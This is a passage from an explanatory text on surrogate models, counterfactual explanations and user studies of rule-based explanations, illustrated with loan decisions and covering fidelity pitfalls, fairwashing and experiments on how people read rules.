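The tree can even be wrong about the applicant. Guidotti and colleagues report that the tree and the model gave the same output for the person being explained in 94.2% of cases on the COMPAS data and 92.5% on German credit records, averaged over three types of model. The other 7.5% of the credit explanations were for the opposite decision, even though the trees had average F1 scores of about 0.99 for matching the model on the artificial neighbours they had learned from. A lender should therefore first check whether the tree and the model give the same output for the applicant, and discard the tree if they don't.

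### Fitting a rule list to the whole model

To make a global surrogate, the lender can use any of the rule learners described earlier, with the model's outputs in place of real outcomes. It runs the model on past applications and gives the results to a program such as CORELS. The share of errors in CORELS's objective is then the share of cases on which the list and the model disagree, which is 1 minus the fidelity.

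In some ways this is easier than learning from real loans. The lender doesn't need to know who repaid, and it can invent more applicants and have the model label them. An ordinary classifier also gives identical applicants the same output, so the contradictions that stop Rivest's algorithm don't arise if the list can use all the model's features.

A short rule list used as a surrogate is still limited in what it can express. For example, if the model's boundary is the diagonal between spare income and repayment, the best nine-rule staircase disagrees with the model only near that boundary. Its errors therefore affect borderline applicants, who may have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

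Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with a single tree fitted to the model's outputs for all the people whose decisions they wanted to explain. Even for these same people, the single tree matched the model only 90.2% of the time on the COMPAS data and 88.0% on the German credit data, below LORE's figures on both. It was also 12 levels deep on COMPAS, while LORE's local trees averaged about five. Ribeiro and colleagues object to global surrogates because a simple model can't capture everything a complex one does, and its readers can't tell where it stops being faithful.

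### What 95% fidelity can hide

Suppose a model denies 100 of 1,000 applicants, and a rule list fitted to it has a fidelity of 95%. The two disagree about 50 people. Fidelity doesn't reveal who they are:

| Where the 50 disagreements fall | Denied by the model, approved by the list | Approved by the model, denied by the list |
|---|---|---|
| All among the denials | 50 of 100 | 0 of 900 |
| Evenly | 5 of 100 | 45 of 900 |
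| All among the approvals | 0 of 100 | 50 of 900 |

In the first row, the list's rules lead to "approve" for half of the applicants the model denied, so those applicants would get a reason for a decision the model did not make. A list that approves everyone would have a fidelity of 90% and explain none of the denials. The lender should measure agreement separately for denials and approvals, because the people who want an explanation are mostly the denied applicants, who are the smaller group.

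Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*. Their program, DeltaXplainer, learns rules that describe where a model and its retrained version give different outputs. In a test on real data with slight random noise, the two models rarely disagreed. A short explanation, with two rules on average, was right 95% of the time about whether they agreed, but it found only 25% of the disagreements. A version with about 62 rules found 39% of them but was right only 93% of the time, so choosing by accuracy would have favored the explanation that found fewer disagreements.

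A surrogate may match the model's output but give the wrong reason for it. Suppose the model denies people with high debt, and most of them live in one district. A rule list that denies everyone from that district could have high fidelity, although the model never uses addresses.

DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, describes a way to test for such false reasons, which it credits to Pornprasit and colleagues (2021). The tester takes a case that meets a rule's conditions, changes it so that it no longer does, and checks whether the model's output changes. Moving applicants out of the district would leave the model's decisions unchanged, which would expose the false rule. But a true rule can also fail this test, because the model may give the same output when the rule's conditions aren't met. For example, if only Ana's missed payment is cleared, she no longer meets the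 conditions of rule 1 of the loan list, but the output is still "deny".

Running the model once is enough to confirm a counterfactual, but a surrogate's reasons are harder to confirm. A rule list that makes the decisions itself needs no such check. This difference could also matter legally, because in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the Court of Justice required an explanation of the principles "actually applied" to a person's data. For the 50 applicants in the first row, the surrogate's principles lead to the opposite result from the model's.

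### Surrogates that hide bias

Many different rule lists can match a model about equally well, so a dishonest lender could publish the one that looks fairest. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) present LaundryML, a program that automatically searches for rule lists that are faithful to an unfair model yet fair by a chosen measure. For models trained on real data, it found lists with high fidelity that were considerably less unfair than the models themselves. The researchers used it both to describe a whole model and to justify individual decisions.

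A rule list with 95% fidelity can hide a gap between a model's denial rates for men and women. Suppose the 1,000 applicants are 500 men and 500 women, and the model denies 25 of the men (5%) and 75 of the women (15%). A rule list that approves 50 of those 75 women but otherwise agrees with the model would have 95% fidelity, yet it would deny 5% of each group. An auditor who could run the model would see the gap by comparing its denial rates for men and women, but someone who had only the published list would not.

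LIME can be fooled in a different way because it runs the model on artificial cases, many of which may not resemble real people. A model could use race to decide realistic cases and apply a harmless rule to unrealistic ones. LIME would then mostly describe the harmless rule. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) developed attacks on LIME and SHAP, another popular method that assigns each feature a contribution to the prediction. *SHLIME* (2025) reprints their figures for the COMPAS data, which show biased classifiers fooling both methods.

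A counterfactual search also tries artificial inputs, so it could end at one where the harmless rule applies. The resulting explanation would be true of the model at that point but would hide the role of race. Requiring counterfactuals to resemble real applicants would make that role harder to hide.

These studies prove that such deception is possible, not that lenders practise it. Publishing a rule list doesn't prevent deception either, unless someone can verify that the lender uses it.

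### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin argues that an explanation made after training must be wrong for some inputs. If a surrogate always agreed with the model, the lender could use the surrogate instead. If they sometimes disagree, people can't fully trust the explanations, and they now depend on two models rather than one. She would therefore want the lender to look first for an accurate, readable model.

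Ribeiro and colleagues, who created LIME, concede that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, but they consider it enough for an explanation to be faithful near the case in question. However, LORE's results show that a local surrogate can be wrong even about the case itself, and LIME's neighbourhood depends on a setting that someone has to choose.

Defenders of surrogates can reply that an accurate readable model may not exist. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that almost no readable rule-based system suits text or images, which have too many features, and that such systems may not be accurate enough on other data. Yet they could describe part of a complex model's behaviour with short rules. For instance, their sentiment model almost always classifies a film review as positive if it contains the words "not" and "bad". Rudin's claim concerns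 data with meaningful features, so text and images are not counterexamples. On ordinary tabular data, short rule lists are usually less accurate than the best complex models, but other readable models come much closer.

Her advice is also of little use to people who can't choose the model. CK, the customer in the Austrian case, could not have replaced the credit agency's model with a rule list. Guidotti and colleagues designed LORE partly for systems whose code is inaccessible, but it assumes that its user can run the model as often as necessary. A court or the company itself might be able to do that, but a rejected applicant usually can't, so she would need the owner's cooperation for a surrogate too.

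The harm an imperfect surrogate does depends on its use. The researcher who sees "Posting" in a LIME explanation can treat it as a lead and check it against the training data. If the lead is false, they lose some time. An applicant who receives a surrogate's rule as the reason for her denial can't investigate it in the same way, so she may act on a false reason or drop a justified complaint. Rudin's objection is therefore strongest when a lender that could have used a readable model gives people a surrogate's reasons instead.

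### Rules for confident predictions

A partial surrogate describes only some of a model's outputs. In *Explaining Confident Black-Box Predictions*, Yao, Levi and colleagues (2025) look for rules that describe when a model is most confident. Most classifiers produce a probability, and someone then chooses the cut-off between "yes" and "no". A surrogate fitted to the yes-or-no answers can change when the cut-off moves, even though the model stays the same.

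Yao and colleagues rank all the cases from lowest to highest probability, so they don't have to choose a cut-off. They score a set of rules by the average rank of the cases it covers, divided by the total number of cases. In their example, the rules cover five of 20 cases, ranked 14, 15, 16, 18 and 20. The average rank is 16.6, so the score is 0.83. The highest possible score for five cases is 0.90, when they are ranked 16 to 20. The score equals the share of covered cases that the model would label "yes", averaged over all possible cut-offs.

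The program starts with a greedily chosen set of rules, then repeatedly swaps one rule for another from a large pool. On six real datasets, sets of at most five rules came within 7.4% of the best possible score. The paper calls these sets "rule lists", but they have no order. Each rule predicts "yes", and a case gets that prediction if it meets any of them, so together the rules form a DNF formula.

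The paper also offers checklists, such as "at least three of these four conditions". A single checklist can replace many rules, as with the majority function on 25 features, which becomes a checklist with 25 conditions and a threshold of 13. Yao and colleagues found that checklists scored slightly worse than their rule sets.

A high average can hide individual errors. If a set covers 100 cases, one case with a very low rank hardly affects the average, even though the rules would be badly wrong about that person.

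### Counterfactual rules for groups

Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, combine surrogates with counterfactuals for many people at once. Their method, T-CREx, works roughly as follows:

1. Train one or more trees on the model's outputs for realistic cases. Every node of a tree corresponds to a box in the space of features.
2. Keep the boxes in which the model gives the wanted output for at least a chosen share of the cases, such as 90%. Discard any box that lies inside another one that passes.
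3. For each part of the feature space, find the box that people there can reach by changing the fewest features. If several boxes tie, prefer the one that contains the most cases.
4. Combine neighbouring parts with the same answer into a "metarule", which describes the people for whom that box is the best target.

In the loan example, a metarule could cover all denied home owners, with the advice to clear their debt while keeping their home. This works for all three kinds of denied home owner, including Ana. Anyone covered by the metarule can see that the others get the same advice, which partly answers the objection that counterfactuals look inconsistent from one customer to the next. The lender can also check whether some groups have to change more than others to be approved.

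The advice is less certain than a tested counterfactual. With a threshold of 90%, the model may still deny up to a tenth of the known cases in a box, so the lender should run the model on each applicant's proposed new figures. T-CREx also counts changed features but ignores the size of the changes, so doubling an income counts as one change, while small improvements in income and debt count as two.

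### Regions that are sufficient and necessary

An anchor gives conditions that are enough for an output, but the model may give the same output to many people who don't meet them. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for a region A of inputs and a region B of outputs that go together in both directions. Inputs inside A should give outputs in B, and inputs outside A should not. They estimate how well a pair of regions does this by multiplying two shares:

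(share of inputs inside A with outputs in B) × (share of inputs outside A with outputs outside B).

In the loan example, let B be "approve" and assume the sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common. If A is "no high debt", both shares are 6 out of 8, and the result is 0.56. If A is "home owner and no high debt", the shares are 4 out of 4 and 8 out of 12, and the result is 0.67. Both conditions have a fidelity of 75% as surrogates, but the new measure distinguishes between them.

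The method finds good regions by replacing this measure with a smooth version and using gradients to adjust the boundaries and the choice of features. The model being explained must therefore be differentiable with respect to its inputs, which rules out random forests and rule lists. LIME, Anchors, LORE and T-CREx need only the model's outputs.

The measure also doesn't solve the problem of the 50 denials. Let B be "deny" and let A contain the 50 applicants whom the surrogate correctly denies. Everyone in A is denied, and 900 of the 950 people outside it are approved, so the score is 1 × 900/950, or about 0.95. The score is high even though half of the denied applicants are outside A, because the approvals far outnumber them.

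## What people understand from rules, counterfactuals and surrogates

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors and LIME on simulated readers, which apply every explanation without error, whereas real people skip conditions, lose their place and guess. Only an experiment with people can show how clear an explanation is to them, and the result depends on what they are asked to do with it.

### Four tasks for a reader

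In the most common task, the reader gets the facts about a new applicant and predicts what the model will decide. Anyone who has the loan list can do this by going down the rules until one applies. Ana's counterfactual describes only her case, so someone who has nothing else can't predict the decision for Ben.

Another task is to say what would change a decision. The counterfactual is more useful here because it gives Ana the answer directly. A reader of the rule list has to work out the answer, and might wrongly suggest clearing only her missed payment.

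A reader may also need to notice that a model is faulty. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, describe a model of pneumonia patients that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Caruana and colleagues found the error by inspecting the model. Asthmatic patients had died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively. Someone with no medical knowledge could predict this model's outputs perfectly without suspecting a problem.

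Finally, people use models to make their own decisions. A doctor who can reproduce a model's output exactly, and always follows it, will also reproduce its mistakes. To do better than the model, the doctor has to know when to overrule it.

Many researchers also ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation or how well they think they understand the model. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, warn that these ratings may not reflect what people have learned, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated mechanisms.

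### Tables, trees and rules

The same model can be easier to read in one layout than in another. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared four layouts: decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the output for each. An oblique rule tests a weighted sum of features, like the rules in a linear decision list.

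Participants solved problems using these layouts. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and voted them the easiest to use.

A table suits prediction because the reader only has to find the right entry. But tables grow quickly with the number of features, so their advantage probably depends on having few features.

It may also depend on the subject matter. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage and colleagues note that Huysmans and colleagues used a credit-scoring problem, while Subramanian and colleagues (1992) found that people preferred trees to tables in games.

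### Keeping track of "else"

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether the order of a rule list makes it harder to understand. They recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford and gave each either a decision set or a rule list. Two different algorithms had learned these models from the same medical records.

Each student wrote two descriptions of the patients the model would diagnose with a particular disease. They also answered ten true-or-false questions, such as whether two facts about a patient were enough to be sure of lung cancer.

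| Measure | Decision set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Length of correct descriptions | 31 words | 121 words |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

A common mistake with the rule list was to describe a rule without excluding the patients already covered by earlier rules. A reader could make a similar mistake with the loan list by copying out rule 1 to describe the denied applicants. Rule 1 covers only four of the eight kinds of denied applicants, and the default denies the other four. To describe those four, the reader has to work out who meets neither rule 2 nor rule 3.

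Lakkaraju and colleagues count this extra work by adding the literals of all earlier rules to each rule's length. By this measure, the three rules of the loan list have two, three and five literals. The rules in the students' list averaged 8.5 literals and those in the decision set 3.2, although the models had nearly the same number of rules (11 and 12).

The experiment is good evidence that people find it hard to describe a whole class from an ordered list, but much weaker evidence about how hard they find prediction. A reader who knows all the facts about a patient can go down the list and stop at the first rule that applies, without combining any negated conditions. The students never had to do this, because their questions concerned either a whole class or a patient about whom they knew only a few facts.

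The type of list matters too. The students' list covered several diseases, so a rule for one disease could depend on earlier rules for others. In the Broward County list, every rule before the default has the same output, so a reader can describe the people predicted to reoffend by copying the rules. Lists like this should cause fewer mistakes, although describing the people covered by the default would still take some work.

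When two rules in a decision set apply to the same patient but predict different diseases, a tie-break chooses between them. The students may have been able to ignore this. The grading guideline that Lakkaraju and colleagues describe required students to explain all the rules for a disease and respect their logical structure, but it didn't mention the tie-break. A description could therefore count as correct and still be wrong about some patients.

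The comparison has two other weaknesses. The models contained different rules, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of order. The average of 397 seconds probably comes from only seven or eight descriptions, because so few students described the list correctly.

### The cost of length and new concepts

Lage and colleagues measured which features of a decision set slow people down. Their rules described which food or medicine suited imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. With the rules in front of them, participants predicted a suitable recommendation, checked whether a given one was suitable, or said whether its suitability would change if one fact about the alien were different.

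The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and divided them among six experiments. They excluded everyone who failed a set of practice questions and six more people who took over five minutes on a single question, which left 367.

The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly:

| Change | Medicine | Recipes |
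|---|---|---|
| One more line of rules | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| A what-if question instead of a prediction, in the tests of length | 21.0 seconds | 13.7 seconds |

A new concept was a combination of conditions that the reader had to evaluate before using a rule. Readers took about 24 seconds longer with five new concepts than with one, but only eight or nine seconds longer with ten lines than with two. New concepts had a statistically significant effect for both recipes and medicine, while repetition had no significant effect for either. Lage and colleagues write that the effect of length was significant only for recipes, but according to the p-values in their table, it was significant only for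 medicine.

The researchers also tried two ways of presenting concepts. Suppose a lender's rules often mention "missed payment and high debt". The lender could define this combination once as "strained" and then use that word, or write out both conditions each time. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the conditions appeared inside the rules, although the researchers had expected definitions to help. Going back and forth between a rule and the definition may have slowed readers down.

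Longer rules and additional concepts had no significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed. What-if questions made people less accurate than prediction questions did. In the tests of rule length, the odds of answering a what-if question correctly were about a quarter of the odds for a prediction question in the medicine tasks, and less than a fifth in the recipe tasks. At a quarter of the odds, someone who gets 95% of predictions right would get about 82% of what-if questions right.

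These questions also gave people the change and asked only about its effect. Finding a change that would flip the output is a different problem, and for long rule lists it can be hard even for a computer. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less accurate at producing such a change than at predicting an output.

The times may not apply to rule lists. A decision set has no order, so an extra line doesn't change the meaning of the lines below it, as it can in a rule list. Nobody in these experiments saw more than ten lines plus definitions. The times also come from people who had already shown they could use such rules. Over half of those recruited were excluded, and many loan applicants might have the same difficulties.

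A short explanation isn't always better. Lage and colleagues cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017), who found that people had more trouble simulating longer models of house prices, but they also cite Kulesza and colleagues (2013), who found that people needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of a recommendation system. These findings are compatible because extra rules take time to read, but people can't take into account rules they never see.

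### Counterfactuals and causes

Researchers have proposed more than 100 methods for computing counterfactuals, but in a review cited by Warren and colleagues, only 21% of 117 papers on the subject included any tests with users. Warren and colleagues ran an experiment in which 127 people recruited online had to predict the output of a fictitious app for checking whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula based on units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person had eaten.

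In the training phase, participants judged 40 cases and saw the correct output after each answer. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five. Another group also saw a cause, for example, that John was over the limit because he drank five units. The control group saw only the correct output. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

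| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Cause | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Half the cases were over the limit, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group, but the difference was fewer than four correct answers out of 80.

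The 2.2-point gap between counterfactuals and causes was not significant, but the study was too small to show that the two forms work equally well. Individual scores varied so much that it would have needed more than 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and it had just over 40.

Satisfaction and trust ratings differed much more. People who saw causal explanations gave significantly lower ratings on both than people who saw counterfactuals. They also gave lower ratings than the control group, though this difference was not significant, and they predicted the app's output at least as well. A lender that chose explanations by customer satisfaction could therefore reject a type that taught people as much as a more popular one.

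It isn't surprising that the explanations taught people so little. The formula combines five features, so the number of units that puts someone over the limit depends on the other four. Each counterfactual shows two points for one person, one on each side of the boundary, and each causal explanation shows only one. Warren and colleagues point out that their causal explanations were not general rules, so the experiment doesn't compare counterfactuals with a rule list, which would tell readers how the app treats other people.

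Participants in all groups got better at judging cases by gender or by whether the person had eaten, but not by units, weight or drinking time. Gender and eating had only two values each, while weight had 36 and drinking time had 60. This difference might favour rule lists, which turn numbers into yes-or-no conditions, but that is a guess because Warren and colleagues didn't give anyone a fixed threshold.

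### Learning a system by trial and error

People can also learn about a model by trying different inputs. Kuhl and colleagues built a game to study this (*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, 2022). The player is a zookeeper who has to discover which plants are good for a group of aliens. In each round, the player chooses a combination of plants, and the group grows or shrinks. At regular intervals, some players see counterfactuals showing which choices would have led to better results.

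In the first experiment, players without counterfactuals learned very little. Kuhl and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with simpler data to find out whether people could learn the game at all without explanations.

The game measures what people do instead of what they think they understand. But a counterfactual also shows the player a better move, which the player can copy without knowing why it works. So doing well in the game doesn't prove that a player could predict the result of an unfamiliar combination.

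*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) uses the same game to compare the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones, which resemble typical cases. People learned better from the closest ones. Artelt and colleagues had recommended plausible counterfactuals because they are more stable, so the explanations that best teach people how a model works may not be the most reliable.

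This may be because the closest counterfactual shows where the decision changes. Dana would have got her loan with a debt of 24% of her income. If the lender tells her that 10% would have been low enough, because approved applicants with her income typically owe that little, she can't tell that 24% would have been too. The abstract setting may also have put plausible counterfactuals at a disadvantage, because players don't know which alien diets are typical, whereas Dana knows which incomes and debts are realistic for her.

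### Rules against examples

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared two forms of explanation. It used a fictitious system that told people with diabetes whether to take more or less insulin than usual, based on six factors, each with its own rule. For instance, the system advised less insulin for someone planning more than 17 minutes of exercise, and more for someone who had slept less than six hours.

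The researchers divided 45 healthy people into three groups. One group read two rules with each piece of advice, one giving the condition that led to it and the other giving the condition that would have led to the opposite advice. Another group saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had been right and one in which the opposite had been right. The third group got no explanation.

The pair of rules resembles the output of LORE, which gives a rule and a counterfactual rule. The past situation with the opposite advice is much like a counterfactual taken from a real case.

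After seeing 18 situations with the system's advice, participants had to predict the advice in 30 new ones and name the factor that decided it. People who had read rules were significantly better at naming the factor than either of the other groups, but neither form of explanation significantly improved predictions of the advice.

The rule group also rated their understanding significantly higher than the group without explanations. But across all participants, these ratings did not correlate significantly with how accurately people made predictions (correlation −0.007) or how well they named the deciding factor (0.19).

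With only about 15 people per group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate improvement in predictions. They had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about as large as the typical spread between individuals. The task may also have been too intuitive, since people without explanations already named the right factor almost 70% of the time, against 33% by chance.

Several participants said they had trouble applying the explanations to new situations. The rule group read the six rules one at a time, had to remember them, and never saw them all together. One person who had received no explanations said they wanted to know the rules behind the advice. The experiment shows that rules shown one at a time may not be enough for prediction, but it doesn't test what people could do with the full list.

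### Reading a surrogate

The researchers wrote the insulin explanations themselves, so every rule was true of the system. A surrogate's rules can be false, which adds a second source of error. Suppose someone applies a surrogate's yes-or-no rules correctly 97% of the time, the rate at which students answered true-or-false questions about decision sets. If the surrogate matches the model on 90% of cases and the two kinds of error are independent, the person will predict the model's output correctly

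0.97 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 87.6%

of the time. The second term covers cases where a reader's mistake cancels out the surrogate's. An experiment that marked answers against the surrogate's rules would report 97%, so researchers need to mark them against the model.

Surrogates that give each feature a weight, as LIME does, may be less useful than counterfactuals for finding unfair decisions. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people judged whether a system was fair. Explanations of how the input would have to change helped them spot unfairness in individual cases better than explanations based on each feature's influence. But counterfactuals may not help with unfairness across many cases, as Wachter and colleagues' law school example showed.

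None of these experiments gave the same people a complete rule list, a counterfactual and a surrogate for the same model. Comparing scores across experiments would be misleading, because they used different models and questions. The students with decision sets could also look at the rules while answering, whereas the people judging drivers had to rely on memory in the second half of the test. Warren and colleagues also caution against generalising from the few earlier experiments on counterfactuals. Some had no control group, and many used too few questions or participants.

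### Following bad advice

In another experiment, van der Waa and colleagues tested whether explanations help people make better decisions. They recruited 45 new participants and gave the insulin system some incorrect thresholds. For example, it advised more insulin for heat only above 31 °C, although the correct threshold was 26 °C. In the learning phase, its advice was right in 12 of 18 situations, and participants found out after each decision whether their own choice was correct.

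Participants then chose a dose in 30 new situations while seeing the system's advice. People who saw rules or examples followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation, whether or not the advice was right, but their decisions were not significantly better. The result for rules was borderline and was affected by excluding one person who had followed only a third of the advice.

An accurate explanation of a system doesn't necessarily expose the system's errors. A rule with a threshold of 31 °C correctly describes what the system does, and it looks as reasonable as one with a threshold of 26 °C. To catch the mistake, participants would have had to remember from the learning phase that 28 °C required a higher dose.

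Longer explanations might make this problem worse. Lage and colleagues cite research by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) on systems that support clinical decisions, in which very detailed explanations increased people's trust in the system but also made them rely on it too much. People given short explanations or none didn't rely on the system too much, but they trusted it less.

Van der Waa and colleagues excluded people with diabetes from the insulin experiment because patients differ in their knowledge and some have misconceptions about the disease. Patients might have done better, because they may know from experience how heat affects them. Excluding them made the groups easier to compare, but it also removed the people most likely to have their own reasons to overrule the system.
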